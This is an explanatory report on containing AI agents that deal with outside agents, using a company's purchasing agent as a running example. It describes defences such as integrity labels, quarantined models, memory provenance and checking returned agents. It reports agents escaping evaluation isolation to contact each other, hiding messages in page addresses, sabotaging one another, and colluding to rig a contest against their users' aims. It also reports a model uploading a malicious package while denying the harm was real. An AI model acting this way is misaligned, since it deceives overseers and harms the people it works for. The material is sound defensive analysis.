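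The isolation protected the institute as designed, and no agent broke out of its virtual machine or attacked the institute's own systems. But the agents could still reach everyone else, including each other. The institute found out when general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and it stopped all the runs within an hour. Real-time monitoring of the evaluations might have caught the agents earlier, but the institute had none.

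A developer might try to prevent contact between agents by letting them read the web but not post to it. This would rule out ordinary wiki edits and GitHub accounts, but agents could still send text in their requests for pages. OpenAI found agents in training that put messages for each other into the addresses of pages they requested, and those addresses appeared in a shared index. To close this channel too, the developer would have to limit each agent to stored copies of pages chosen in advance, and the agent would lose access to all other pages.

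### Agents that share a system but no channel

An experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 is relevant to developers who are considering blocking all communication between agents. It shows what can happen when agents have no agreed way to communicate but can still change each other's work. Anthropic gave three copies of one model their own computers and asked each to port the same Python program, stored on a fourth computer, to another language. Each agent was given a different target language and wasn't told about the others. The agents had four hours per episode, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model.

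The agents soon noticed that somebody kept undoing their work. They all quickly assumed this was deliberate and began to sabotage each other. They disabled each other's accounts, ran programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised their own code as someone else's. Nobody had instructed them to attack anyone, and no hostile outsider was involved.

Agents running Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of episodes, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Agents made peace by leaving explanations and apologies in files or in the notes attached to code changes. They often removed their hostile programs and asked for a person to step in. More capable agents were not always gentler before reaching a truce, and some running Mythos models first locked out their rivals and only later restored their access.

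In another Anthropic experiment, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic suggests that a central forum could help agents agree on how to share such a system, depending on their instructions and how cooperative the model is.

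Both experiments set up the problem on purpose, so they don't show how often such conflicts occur, although Anthropic based the conflict experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. All the agents in that experiment were copies of one model. The experiments suggest that a developer shouldn't remove communication between agents while leaving them shared write access. If agents have to work in the same files, they need either an intended communication channel that the developer can read or a rule that only one of them may change a given file at a time.

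A truce between agents can also work against a developer's interests. In several episodes, agents running Mythos 5 agreed to a speed contest between their versions. The agent writing in Rust considered how to propose measurements that looked neutral but would favour Rust. The losers then handed over the code and gave up on what their users had asked for. Similarly, a purchasing agent might agree with a supplier's agent on a fair-looking way to compare products, and return having conceded something its company would have refused.

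### A channel inventory for the purchasing agent

To contain the purchasing agent, the company first has to list everything the agent shares with anyone else. For each resource, it asks who can write to it, who reads it, and whether the company can make it read-only or give each run its own copy. A plausible list for the software purchase looks like this:

| Resource | Who can write to it | Who reads it | What the company can do |
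|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with the supplier | Both companies' agents | Both companies' agents | Use a separate relay for each supplier and run; read-only would prevent negotiation |
| Supplier's website | The supplier, perhaps other customers | The purchasing agent | Make it read-only, except for the order form |
| The rest of the web | Almost anyone | Almost anyone | Provide stored copies of chosen pages |
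| Package service | Software publishers, and possibly every agent through its requests | All the company's agents | Fix the list of packages and give each run its own copy |
| Working folder | The purchasing agent, including files it downloads | The manager and the morning session | Create a new folder for each run |
| Memory file | Every session | Every later session, automatically | Make it read-only during contact and put new notes in a separate file |
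| Email and other accounts | Outside senders and any agent with the login | Staff and any agent with the login | Give each run its own login, which expires |
| Internal task queue | Internal agents and staff | Internal agents | Remove access during contact |
| Shared request limits and computing power | Every run, through how much it uses | Every run, through delays and refusals | Give each run a fixed share |
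| Logs | The harness and the relay | Security staff | Keep them where no agent can reach them |

The developer should be suspicious of "read-only" access until it has tested it. OpenAI's agents could post messages using permission to install software, which sounds like it only allows reading. The developer can test for this by having one run leave a harmless random word wherever it can and having another run look for it. It can also ask two capable agents to try to pass each other a word by any means within the test environment. They may find channels that are missing from the table, although a failed attempt doesn't prove that none exist.

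A separate copy for each run helps only if nothing carries over from earlier runs. If the company reuses a folder or leaves files in the package service, the next agent can find whatever an earlier agent left there. Logins should not carry over either. In the UK AISI runs, later agents used accounts that an earlier one had created, so the company should also look for accounts that its agents opened on outside sites.

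The company can probably leave the row on computing power for last. Giving each run a fixed share removes most of the effect that agents have on each other, and two cooperating agents would need a lot of effort to hide messages in small delays. The package service deserves attention much sooner, because it carries real text and connects every agent in the company. Under Lampson's rule, the company also has to check what the service can reach. If the service can connect to the internet, every agent that uses it potentially can too.

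People can also carry text from outside agents to internal ones. The manager who receives the purchasing agent's summary may paste it into a request to another internal agent, which then receives the text as an instruction from a trusted person. Changing folder permissions doesn't prevent this, but the company could mark the summary as material from outside and tell the manager not to forward it to agents.

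After these changes, the evening session can still affect the morning session through the working folder and the notes it wrote during the negotiation. The company can't make these entirely unreadable, because it needs the price, the contract terms and the installation script. But it can stop the harness from loading them automatically, so that nothing from the negotiation reaches an internal agent until somebody approves it.

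## Deciding what may come back in

The morning session needs some of what the purchasing agent learned, so the company has to decide which parts the session may use. Checking every line takes time, and harmful notes often look like ordinary ones. With an older method from computer security, the company would decide mainly by a note's source rather than its wording.

### Labels that only fall

Kenneth Biba's 1977 model protects reliable data from unreliable data by giving each piece of data and each program an integrity label, which marks how far the developer trusts its source. As *SPA* (2026) summarises the principle for AI agents, data with a low label should not influence actions that need inputs with a higher one. For example, a company may store a stranger's file on its disk but must not let the file determine what the company installs.

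Under the model's low-water-mark rule, a program may read anything, but its label falls to the lowest label it has read:

new label = the lower of (current label, label of what it just read)

Everything the agent writes gets the agent's current label. Suppose the only labels are trusted and untrusted. The purchasing agent starts as trusted and stays trusted while it reads the company's list of requirements. When it receives a greeting from the supplier's agent, it becomes untrusted. Every note it writes from then on is also untrusted, even an accurate copy of the company's requirements.

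This applies even to a greeting because the harness has no reliable way to be more precise. Ordinary software can label each variable separately, but, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out, a language model processes its context as one stream of text that may combine many sources. The harness can't tell which sentence led to which note, so it has to assume that any sentence could have led to any note.

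Labels can carry more detail than "trusted" or "untrusted". *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a label that lists everyone who could have written a piece of data. When an agent combines two pieces, it combines their lists. With such labels, the company could keep one supplier's claims apart from another's. But the list would be incomplete if a supplier's agent passed on a subcontractor's text without naming the subcontractor.

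Under the low-water-mark rule, an agent's label never rises again once it has dropped. The company can always start a fresh, trusted session with none of the returned state, but that session won't have the negotiated price. To use anything from the negotiation, the company has to endorse it, which *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) defines as letting less trusted data influence a protected decision. Deciding what to endorse is the hardest part of the scheme, because the negotiation is pointless unless the company endorses some of its results, but the labels give no protection if it endorses whatever looks reasonable.

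Costa and colleagues mention the option of running returned text through a prompt-injection filter and endorsing whatever passes, but they warn that this can weaken the guarantees. Their concern seems justified, since the filters described earlier scored near chance at spotting false claims of authority.

### Fields instead of prose

Endorsement is safer when the content has little room for instructions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts an untrusted email into one of a few fixed categories and uses the category as the subject line of its reply. The sender can influence which category the agent picks but can't add a new one. Ordinary code has to check that the answer is on the list, because a model that has read the email might return something else.

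If a field accepts *n* different values, an outsider can pass at most log₂ *n* bits through it. A choice among eight licences carries up to 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. A whole-number price from 0 to 100,000 has 100,001 possible values, so it carries up to about 17 bits. A 500-character free-text field can carry far more, up to about 3,300 bits, because each character can be any of the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard and so carries up to about 6.6 bits.

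The relay's form from the previous section has a price, a delivery date within the next year, a choice of licence and a box for 500 characters. The first three fields together carry about 28 bits, so the text box accounts for over 99% of the form's capacity. Deleting the box therefore reduces that capacity far more than rounding the price does. Over 20 rounds, the first three fields could still carry about 560 bits, enough for a sentence of 85 characters.

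*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests giving each output a graded label that estimates how much information it carries about its untrusted inputs.

The number of bits limits what an outsider can express, but not how much damage a wrong answer can do. A false price or bank account number fits its field as well as a true one. If a field records whether the product has passed the company's security review, a single false bit could put unreviewed software on every server.

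The form should therefore have fields only for facts the outsider is entitled to decide. The supplier sets its own price, so the company can take the price from the supplier and check it against the signed quote. The form shouldn't have a field for whether the product has passed review, because the company should get that from its own records.

### Hiding the text from the model

FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps untrusted text where the main model can't read it. Say the supplier's agent sends a long proposal. The harness stores the proposal in a variable and puts only the variable's name in the model's prompt. The model can then call a tool to email the variable to the manager, and the harness inserts the text just before sending. Because the model has seen only the name, its label stays trusted. The policy can require a trusted choice of recipient while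 allowing untrusted text in the email's body.

To get a summary, the main model sends the variable to a second, quarantined model that has no tools, and the answer goes into another hidden variable. Simon Willison proposed this design in 2023 as the "dual-LLM pattern". A planted sentence can still spoil the summary, for example by telling the quarantined model to return nothing. The main model would then send the manager an empty email, but the sentence could not make it send anything to anyone else.

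The design is harder to use when the next step depends on what the hidden text contains, as when the agent should book a call only if the supplier asked for one. The main model could open the variable, but that would lower the model's own trust label. FIDES can instead restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no. The harness labels the answer as an untrusted Boolean, and a policy can accept it for some actions because the outsider can influence only one bit.

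Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which assistants do office, travel, banking and chat tasks while attackers plant instructions in the material the assistants read. Without a defence, 152 attacks succeeded against GPT-4o, an older model. With hidden variables alone, 21 succeeded, because the model could open a variable and continue the task. When the harness also enforced the policy on labels, AgentDojo's automatic scorer counted three successful attacks, but the researchers judged these harmless or wrongly scored and counted none.

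Without any attack, the agents completed these shares of their tasks:

| Setting | No defence | Label checks only | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack chat | 93% | 20% | 48% |

On average across the four settings, label checks alone cut task completion from 84% to 42%, and FIDES brought it back up to 50%. Travel was an exception because many of its tools could safely run in an untrusted context. The checks didn't lower completion there, and the variables only led the model to make mistakes.

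Some of this loss will shrink as models improve. With o1, a stronger model of the time, FIDES's average lead over label checks alone grew from 8 to 16 percentage points because o1 handled variables better. The rest of the loss comes from the tasks. About 44% of the banking tasks depended on what the data contained, and many of those required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which a policy against obeying untrusted text has to block. One-bit answers might let the agent complete some of these tasks, but Costa and colleagues did not include that feature in the version they tested.

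The untrusted labels also covered exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks used. This makes the comparison clean, but a company won't know in advance which fields attackers will write to. If it labels too few, it will be less safe than these results suggest, and if it labels too many, it will get less work done.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applied FIDES's policy on AgentDojo using a different enforcement system, FORGE. The agents completed 33% of tasks, and attacks succeeded 0.6% of the time. Under a policy based on where data came from, the agents completed 63% of tasks, and attacks succeeded 0.9% of the time. Most companies would accept the slightly higher attack success rate to get nearly twice as many tasks completed, unless a single successful attack could empty their bank account.

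### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, sets the agent's plan before any outsider can influence it. The main model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the program uses a restricted form of Python. An interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the company's policies before every tool call. A quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text, as in FIDES.

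For the purchasing agent, the program might request prices from three suppliers, discard any above $20,000 and send the lowest to the manager. A supplier's text could change which offer the program selects, but it couldn't add a step that copies the company's code. The scheme suits real negotiation less well. If a supplier offers a free third year in exchange for a longer contract, the program has no step for handling that offer unless the planner included one in advance.

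Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two newer models, GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5. CaMeL completed 37.5% of tasks with either model when its policy checks were on, and 67% and 71% when they were off. The checks made little difference to security in these tests. CaMeL resisted 617 of 622 attacks without them and all 588 with them. Most of the protection therefore seems to have come from the fixed plan, although the checks might matter more against attacks that plant a false value without changing the plan.

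Garby and colleagues also found a gap in how CaMeL handles failure. When a program fails, CaMeL asks the main model to write another, and the new attempt starts as trusted even though it depends on error messages from the last one. Those messages may reflect untrusted data, so a retry can carry information from outsiders back to the trusted planner without the label marking it as untrusted. CaMeL censors the messages to reduce this risk, but without a formal guarantee.

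Their own agent, RANDORI, avoids this by writing and debugging its program in an artificial world where every tool response is safe, and only then running it on real data. The planner may also write endorsements into the program. For example, if a user asks the agent to find a friend's payment details on a website and send $50, untrusted data has to reach the payment tool. The planner can approve that one flow before it has read anything on the website, so the website can't influence the decision.

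RANDORI completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 and, across three models, resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. With Qwen3.7-plus, it completed 75% of tasks with endorsements and 62.5% without them. The people who built RANDORI made these comparisons, using only 16 different tasks. The margins of error are around 20 percentage points, so the gap between results with and without endorsements could easily be chance. The drop when CaMeL's checks are turned on is larger and appeared with both models.

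### Leaving out what a step doesn't need

An agent may not need everything in its context for every step. After an hour with the supplier, the purchasing agent can book a meeting room without rereading the sales pitch. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses this to keep labels from falling more than necessary. Before each step, a screening program guesses which parts of the history matter. The harness blanks out any other parts whose labels would lower the step's trust, and the step takes its label from the remaining text.

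Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One uses a second language model to pick out the relevant parts of the input, and the other uses a small network trained on attention scores, which estimate how strongly each part of the input affects the output. The second was 81% accurate on test data. That would be poor for a filter that had to recognise attacks, but a screener's mistakes don't let untrusted text influence an action under a trusted label. If the screener leaves out something relevant, the model works without it and may do the task badly. Keeping something irrelevant lowers the trust label, so the harness may block a harmless step.

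On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every targeted attack and lost about 2% of task completion under attack. This looks like a much smaller loss than with FIDES or CaMeL, but the systems ran with different models, labels and policies, so these results can't be used to rank them. RTBAS also prompts the user when the label is too low for an action, which gives it an extra way to finish a task.

### Asking a person

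A strict policy can block actions the user wants. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asks an agent to look up a recipe for lamingtons, an Australian cake, and buy any special ingredients. The policy blocks the purchase because the recipe website influences what the agent buys, but a person can look at the shopping list and approve it in seconds.

People check requests less carefully when they are asked for approval too often. Zhong and colleagues criticise OpenAI's GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT, for requiring confirmation of every tool call, because tired users start approving without reading. RTBAS requests confirmation only when the labels don't permit the action. Measures of task completion don't include the time people spend answering these requests, so two systems with the same score may require very different amounts of attention.

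The company also has to decide what the person is approving. Prudentia, a planner from *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), separates permission to trust data from approval of an action, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes. Approving an $18,000 order covers only that order, but endorsing the agent's memory file lets the file influence every later session that loads it, including sessions with permissions nobody has granted yet. The manager can judge the order from the screen, but would have to imagine all the memory file's future uses to judge it. Companies should ask for approval of single actions where they can, and rarely ask anyone to endorse whole files.

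### An outside agent and an inside agent

The company can also divide the work between an outside agent, which talks to suppliers and has no access to the code, and an inside agent, which has access to the code and never reads the suppliers' text. This stops the inside agent's label from falling only if the company controls what passes between the two agents.

Multi-CaMeL, a 2026 design, sends trusted instructions between agents through one channel and data from tools through another. The receiving planner never gets the data as part of its instructions. In the purchasing example, the manager's request to install the software would go through the first channel and the supplier's notes through the second. The inside agent could store the notes or pass them to a quarantined model, but a line in them about skipping the security review wouldn't reach its planner.

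The outside agent can also be temporary. In Garby and colleagues' programming language, an agent can copy its conversation, let the copy read untrusted text, take back one value and discard the copy. The value keeps its untrusted label until something endorses it, but the original conversation stays clean. *APPA* (2026) likewise confines the reading of untrusted data to a separate branch of the agent's work. It argues that if a label can only fall, one untrusted message leaves the agent permanently stuck, and developers then improvise retries to work around this.

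In APPA's tests, no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected episodes, and the agents completed between 64% and 91% of their tasks. With that many independent trials, the true success rate for the same kinds of attack is probably below about 0.2%. That is encouraging, but an attacker who studies the system will look for attacks that the tests left out.

### How labels get lost

All these systems assume that the label stays attached to the text. An agent's memory is a likely place to lose it. In the authority collapse described earlier, a stored claim loses the limits that came with its source. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens and what it leads to.

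They wrote 350 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contain the same claim, such as where the user lives. In one, the user states it directly. In the other, it comes only from a source with no authority to settle the matter, such as a third party's report. A later task calls for an action based on the claim, and taking that action is correct in the first case and forbidden in the second. The claim may be true even when the action is forbidden. For example, a calendar can correctly show that Tuesday is free, but it can't establish that the user wants a meeting then.

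Zhan and colleagues combined seven ways of writing memories, most modelled on widely used products, with seven language models. Authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations, and the remaining one had stored none of the unauthorised claims. Averaged over all combinations, the systems did not store 74% of these claims, stored 8% with their limits intact and stored 18% without them. About two-thirds of the stored claims had therefore lost their limits.

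Forgetting also explains why some models looked safe. GPT-5.5 gave false authority to only 5% of the claims, compared with 30% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it kept far fewer of them. When the researchers required one memory system to keep the claim, the share with false authority rose from 22% to 56%. Also telling it to record who had made the claim and whether the user had agreed lowered the share to 10%. Better instructions help a great deal, but a memory system that runs every night would still accumulate errors.

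The next experiment gave models a ready-made memory and measured whether they acted on it:

| What the model received | Acted without authority | Acted with authority |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim and a general warning about unreliable memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim with its source described in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim with a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
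| The claim with both source and label | 2.7% | 53.9% |
| The claim with the lowest label of any source in the conversation | 5.1% | 5.1% |

When the models were given only the claim, they were as likely to act on a stranger's report as on the user's own words. A general warning made them more cautious about everything. Describing the source in words helped less than one might expect, but a source label chosen from a small fixed set worked well.

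In a full run, from conversation to stored memory to action, the system also has to produce the label. The researchers had a model pick out the message that best supported each memory, and ordinary code turned that message's source into a label. With labels, unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 cases (16.9%) to none, and the agents completed 140 authorised tasks, compared with 139 without labels. This test used one combination of models, and the attacker couldn't alter the records of who had written what. A true failure rate of almost 1% could also have produced no failures in 350 cases.

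The models in these tests had to obey the labels themselves, and GPT-5.4 mini often didn't. Even with correct labels, it took 33% of the unauthorised actions when the memory omitted the source. The harness should therefore check the label in code and refuse unauthorised actions, as FIDES and CaMeL do, because a model can ignore a label in its prompt.

The harness also has to attach the labels, because an attacker can write false claims into a text, such as "verified by the security team". Shah and Kathrotia cite a replay of agent logs in which one planted line about a text's origin defeated a simple provenance check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. The harness has a record of which tool call returned the text, so it can label the text from that record and ignore any claims inside it.

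Content can also lose its label when an agent saves it to an ordinary file. Zhong and colleagues describe a similar problem with two tools, one that can send private messages and another that returns sent messages as public data. An agent can turn private data into public data by messaging its own user and reading the message back. Similarly, if the purchasing agent writes an untrusted note to a folder that doesn't store labels, the morning session reads the note as a trusted company file. The simplest protection is to treat any file without a label as untrusted. The company can also keep the labels in its audit records to help trace a compromise later.

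### When everything is untrusted

A company that takes every precaution at once may end up with agents that can't do anything. This happened in the last row of the table, where each memory got the lowest label of any source in the conversation, which is the low-water-mark rule applied to a whole session. Unauthorised actions fell to 5.1%, but so did authorised ones. In the full run, both fell to zero, so a developer who looked only at the attack figures would think the defence was perfect.

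Compaction causes the same problem. If a summary covers fifty messages and takes the lowest trust label among them, one greeting from the supplier makes the whole summary untrusted, including the manager's instructions. Shah and Kathrotia suggest several ways to avoid this. The harness can summarise trusted and untrusted messages separately, or track the source of each claim. It can also replace old tool results with placeholders, so that they need no rewriting, or keep untrusted results in variables from the start.

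The purchasing agent's notes should therefore come back in two files. The harness copies the company's requirements and the manager's instructions into the first file directly from the original messages, because they would become untrusted if the agent rewrote them after meeting the supplier. The second file holds everything the agent learned or wrote during the negotiation, with a source for each claim. The morning session can load the first file normally and get the price from a field in the second.

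The company can test its own arrangement with pairs like those of Zhan and colleagues. In one run, the manager writes that the new software may skip the security review. In the other, the supplier writes the same sentence. If the morning session skips the review both times, the label was lost between the two sessions. If it requires the review both times, and the manager has the authority to waive it, the labels are so strict that staff will soon look for a way around them.

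## Examining a returned agent

Integrity labels can limit which decisions an agent's notes influence, but they don't show whether outside contact has compromised the agent. So a company that wants to bring back the purchasing agent itself, with its working context and memory, has to examine it.

Computer scientists faced a similar problem in the 1990s with mobile agents, programs that could pause on one computer, move to another with their data and carry on there. *Mobile Agent Security* (Jansen and Karygiannis, 1999), a guide written for NIST, the US standards institute, describes such agents negotiating deliveries with suppliers, bidding in auctions and comparing prices. NIST withdrew the guide in 2018 because technology had become much more complex, but the owner of an agent still has to find out what happened to it while it was away.

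### Checks on travelling programs

*A Protocol to Detect Malicious Hosts Attacks by Using Reference States* (Hohl, 1999) gives the example of an agent that visits flower shops, remembers the lowest price and the shop that offered it, and then buys the flowers there with electronic money it carries. Each shop's computer runs the agent during its visit, so a dishonest shop could replace the name of the best shop with its own, or make the agent ignore other offers by running its code incorrectly.

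In 1996, Farmer, Guttman and Swarup proposed state appraisal, in which the agent's programmer writes rules in advance that define a valid state. The next computer checks the agent's state against these rules before running it. Jansen and Karygiannis explain that the result determines the agent's privileges. An agent that breaks a basic rule may get none, while one that fails a lesser condition may get a restricted set.

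For the flower agent, one rule might be that the money left and the money spent add up to the original budget. Another might be that the shop recorded as best is on the list of shops to visit. The second rule would catch an invented shop, but not a listed shop that had put its own name in place of a cheaper rival's. Jansen and Karygiannis expected this kind of problem because subtle attacks are hard to foresee, though rules for obvious ones are easy to write. Even the inventors of state appraisal accepted that it may not always be possible to tell a normal result from a deceptive one.

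In *Cryptographic Traces for Mobile Agents*, Vigna (1998) proposed checking how each computer had run the agent. As Hohl describes the method, the computer records every statement it executes, along with the value of any variable that received outside input. It computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of this record and another of the agent's final state, then signs both hashes and sends them on with the agent.

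If the agent's owner later becomes suspicious, she requests the full record and checks it against the fingerprint. She then reruns the agent from its starting state with the recorded inputs. If she gets the same final state, the computer ran the agent correctly. Jansen and Karygiannis point out that the records are large and numerous, and that owners check them only occasionally, for instance when something already looks wrong. Hohl's own protocol makes each computer check the previous one immediately, which roughly doubles the computation needed to run the agent.

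A rerun can't detect that a computer gave the agent false input. If a shop falsely tells the agent that a rival has closed, the rerun uses the same false statement and gets the same result. Hohl lists this among the attacks his method can't detect, along with attacks that only read the agent's secrets.

This limitation matters much more for today's agents. The purchasing agent normally runs on its own developer's harness, so the software almost certainly ran correctly. The supplier influences the agent only through input. A perfect trace would confirm that the agent read the supplier's messages and then wrote its memory file, which nobody disputes.

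Rerunning a language model is also less informative, because the model may write different notes when given the same messages. The harness could also record and replay all the model's outputs, but the rerun would then test only the harness.

### Rules for prose

State appraisal still works for the parts of an agent's state that have a fixed form. The company can require that the price be within the approved budget, the bank account match the signed quote, and the list of tools be unchanged.

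The rest of the purchasing agent's state is prose. Suppose its memory file contains the sentence "the installer needs administrator rights". This may be true, so a rule against mentioning administrator rights would also reject honest reports. The sentence could be acceptable if it came from the company's own engineer but not if it came from the supplier. It could also be worded in many other ways, and its effect may depend on another note. For example, an instruction to use the usual procedure for this supplier is harmless unless another note describes a harmful procedure.

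In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), researchers added false statements to an established benchmark for agent memory. They concluded that a better detector of the same type wouldn't solve the problem, because telling a false statement from a true one generally requires information from outside the text. The company has some of that information, including its own review records and the supplier's signed quote. A model that reads the memory file without these can only judge whether the claims sound plausible.

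The researchers also found that ranking memories by how much their source is trusted can sharply reduce accuracy. An untrusted memory could never outrank a moderately similar trusted one. Across 120 questions, none of the memories that held the evidence survived the ranking, and accuracy fell to about 4%. As with the strictest integrity labels, anyone measuring only the share of attacks that succeed would have missed this damage.

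### Comparing files with the departure snapshot

The easiest check is to compare every returned file with the departure snapshot. The harness can do this exactly by fingerprinting each file before the agent leaves and after it returns. This check works best for files that outside contact should never change, such as standing instructions, tool descriptions and installed programs.

In Papadopoulos and colleagues' chain experiment, infected agents usually stored the message in SOUL.md. A developer that allowed no changes to that file during outside contact would have noticed most of the infections without understanding the message. Comparing installed programs would also have revealed the altered copy of git.

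The memory file is supposed to change, so a difference there only shows the developer which lines to read. This is especially useful for deletions, because someone who reads only the returned file wouldn't notice that a line requiring a security review has disappeared.

A file comparison can't detect changes outside the files. For example, the link to the "constitution" described earlier stayed the same when outsiders edited the document. If the harness continues the same session, the developer also needs to compare the working context.

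### A second model as reader

A developer can have a separate model read the changed lines much faster than people could. But harmful notes can sound reasonable, as in the screening experiment of Das and colleagues. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes an earlier study of MINJA, an attack that plants false memories using only ordinary queries. That study reported that over 95% of injections succeeded, and that moderation filters and memory cleaning were ineffective because the planted text contained plausible reasoning and looked harmless in context. The 2026 paper cautions that these tests used largely idealised settings and that few researchers had measured how well the defences work.

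*MEMSAD* (2026) compares a model that reads each new memory with a program that looks for statistical anomalies. The model, GPT-4o mini, which was small and already old, took about 1.2 seconds per memory, while the anomaly detector took less than a thousandth of a second. The researchers suggest running the detector on every memory and sending only borderline cases to the model. That saves time, but a false claim in ordinary language might never look odd enough to reach the model.

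Mem0 is a memory product in which a model rewrites each memory before storing it. In tests, this rewriting completely stopped an attack called AgentPoison by removing the specially optimised text that the attack relied on to get retrieved. Rewriting would do much less against a plain false sentence, because the sentence's meaning would survive.

Papadopoulos and colleagues scored memory files using a judge model with separate scoring instructions for each ideology. Examining a returned agent is harder, because the developer usually doesn't know whether to look for a false bank account, a missing security check or a new interest in whales.

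The reader may also accept the agent's own explanation. In one incident that Anthropic examined, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The model kept writing that everything around it was simulated. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They would have missed this incident because they judged from the reasoning that no real harm was occurring, but they caught the other incidents.

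Anthropic's examination used methods that a developer could also use on a returned agent, although no outside agent was involved. In one test, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs of the original run one at a time, without the preceding history. These copies judged 79% of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions.

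This suggests that a reader should see the raw material before the agent's account of it. For the purchasing agent, the developer could first show the reader each supplier message alone and ask what the supplier wants, then show it the agent's notes. The reader still needs to go over the whole conversation as well, because several messages may be harmful only in combination. The reader is also exposed to the supplier's text, so it should have no tools and answer in fixed categories, like the quarantined model in FIDES.

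### Asking the agent

The developer can also question the returned agent. Anthropic did this by pausing the recorded Mythos 5 run at many points and asking the model whether its actions might affect real systems.

The answers depended heavily on when Anthropic asked. Shortly after the model committed to uploading the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged a possible real-world effect. Within about 200 further actions, the share had fallen to 15%. It fell to nearly zero after the harness first compacted the context, then jumped to about 40% after the second compaction before settling near 30%. A developer who asked at only one point could therefore have concluded that the model usually acknowledged a possible effect, or that it almost never did.

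The wording of the question also affected the model's answers. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question included a promise that its operators wouldn't read the reply, compared with 13% otherwise. When the model admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model withdrew the admission and insisted that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

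An admission from a returned agent is worth investigating, but a denial is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. The harness can put each question to a separate copy of the session, so that earlier questions don't influence later answers. It can also put the same questions to the snapshot taken before the agent left, because a strange answer isn't evidence of the supplier's influence if the snapshot gives it too.

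The most useful questions have answers that the company can check. For example, the company can ask, "What has to happen before you install this supplier's software?" The agent then only has to describe the procedure it would follow, whereas "Have you been compromised?" would require it to judge itself. If the agent leaves out the security review, the company has found a problem, even if the agent honestly believes that no review is necessary. However, a planted note may concern something that nobody thought to ask about.

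Anthropic also used tools that translate the model's internal activity into words. These gave weak evidence that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. The tools can produce false explanations, and most companies that use agents can't access a model's internals, so this method is currently of little use to them.

### Running the agent beside its snapshot

The test that most closely matches the definition of compromise compares the returned agent's behaviour with its snapshot's. The company puts copies of both in a test environment with fake credentials and gives them the same tasks and legitimate information. It then counts how often each takes an action the company would reject.

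An agent's behaviour can reveal problems that don't show in what it says. In a related test, Anthropic restarted the Mythos 5 run from a chosen point after editing the evidence to make the real internet easier to recognise. The share of runs in which the model remarked, just before committing to its plan, that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it went on acting outside its test environment in about 45% of runs, with or without the edits. Someone who judged only the remarks would have thought the clearer evidence made the model much safer.

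A single run can also mislead. In another of the incidents, an internal research model broke into a company's systems, realised they were real and stopped on its own. Anthropic at first found this encouraging. But when it later restarted the run from various points, the model usually continued the attack, so Anthropic now thinks the model may have stopped by chance.

Smaller changes in behavior take more runs to detect. If the snapshot skips the security review in 5% of runs and the returned agent skips it in 50%, about 15 runs of each would usually be enough to notice the difference. If the returned agent skips it in 10%, the company would need more than 400 runs of each. Both figures assume an 80% chance of detecting the difference and the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance. Comparing files takes seconds, so it makes sense to do that first and save the test runs for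 agents whose changes look important.

The test runs also need to be long enough. When Anthropic added a reminder to stay within the task, Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of cases if the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. A test that begins with fresh instructions and ends after one step could make an agent look much more obedient than it would be an hour into the job.

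An advantage of comparing two agents is that a grader's mistakes tend to affect both. For this reason, Anthropic, which used models to classify many of its results, is most confident in comparisons between conditions. Absolute rates depend more on how strict the grader is.

Side-by-side runs can't detect a dormant compromise if its trigger never comes up, and an agent that recognises the test may behave differently. When Anthropic rebuilt part of the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their results are weak evidence of what they would do in a real one.

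### A thousand returns

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms if compromise is rare. Suppose a company examines 1,000 returned agents, of which 1% are compromised. Its test detects 90% of compromised agents and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 compromised agents | 9 | 1 |
| 990 clean agents | about 50 | about 940 |

Only 9 of roughly 59 alarms, about 15%, are real. If investigating each alarm takes two hours, the company spends about 100 hours on clean agents. Staff who find nothing wrong five times out of six may also start to dismiss alarms without looking closely.

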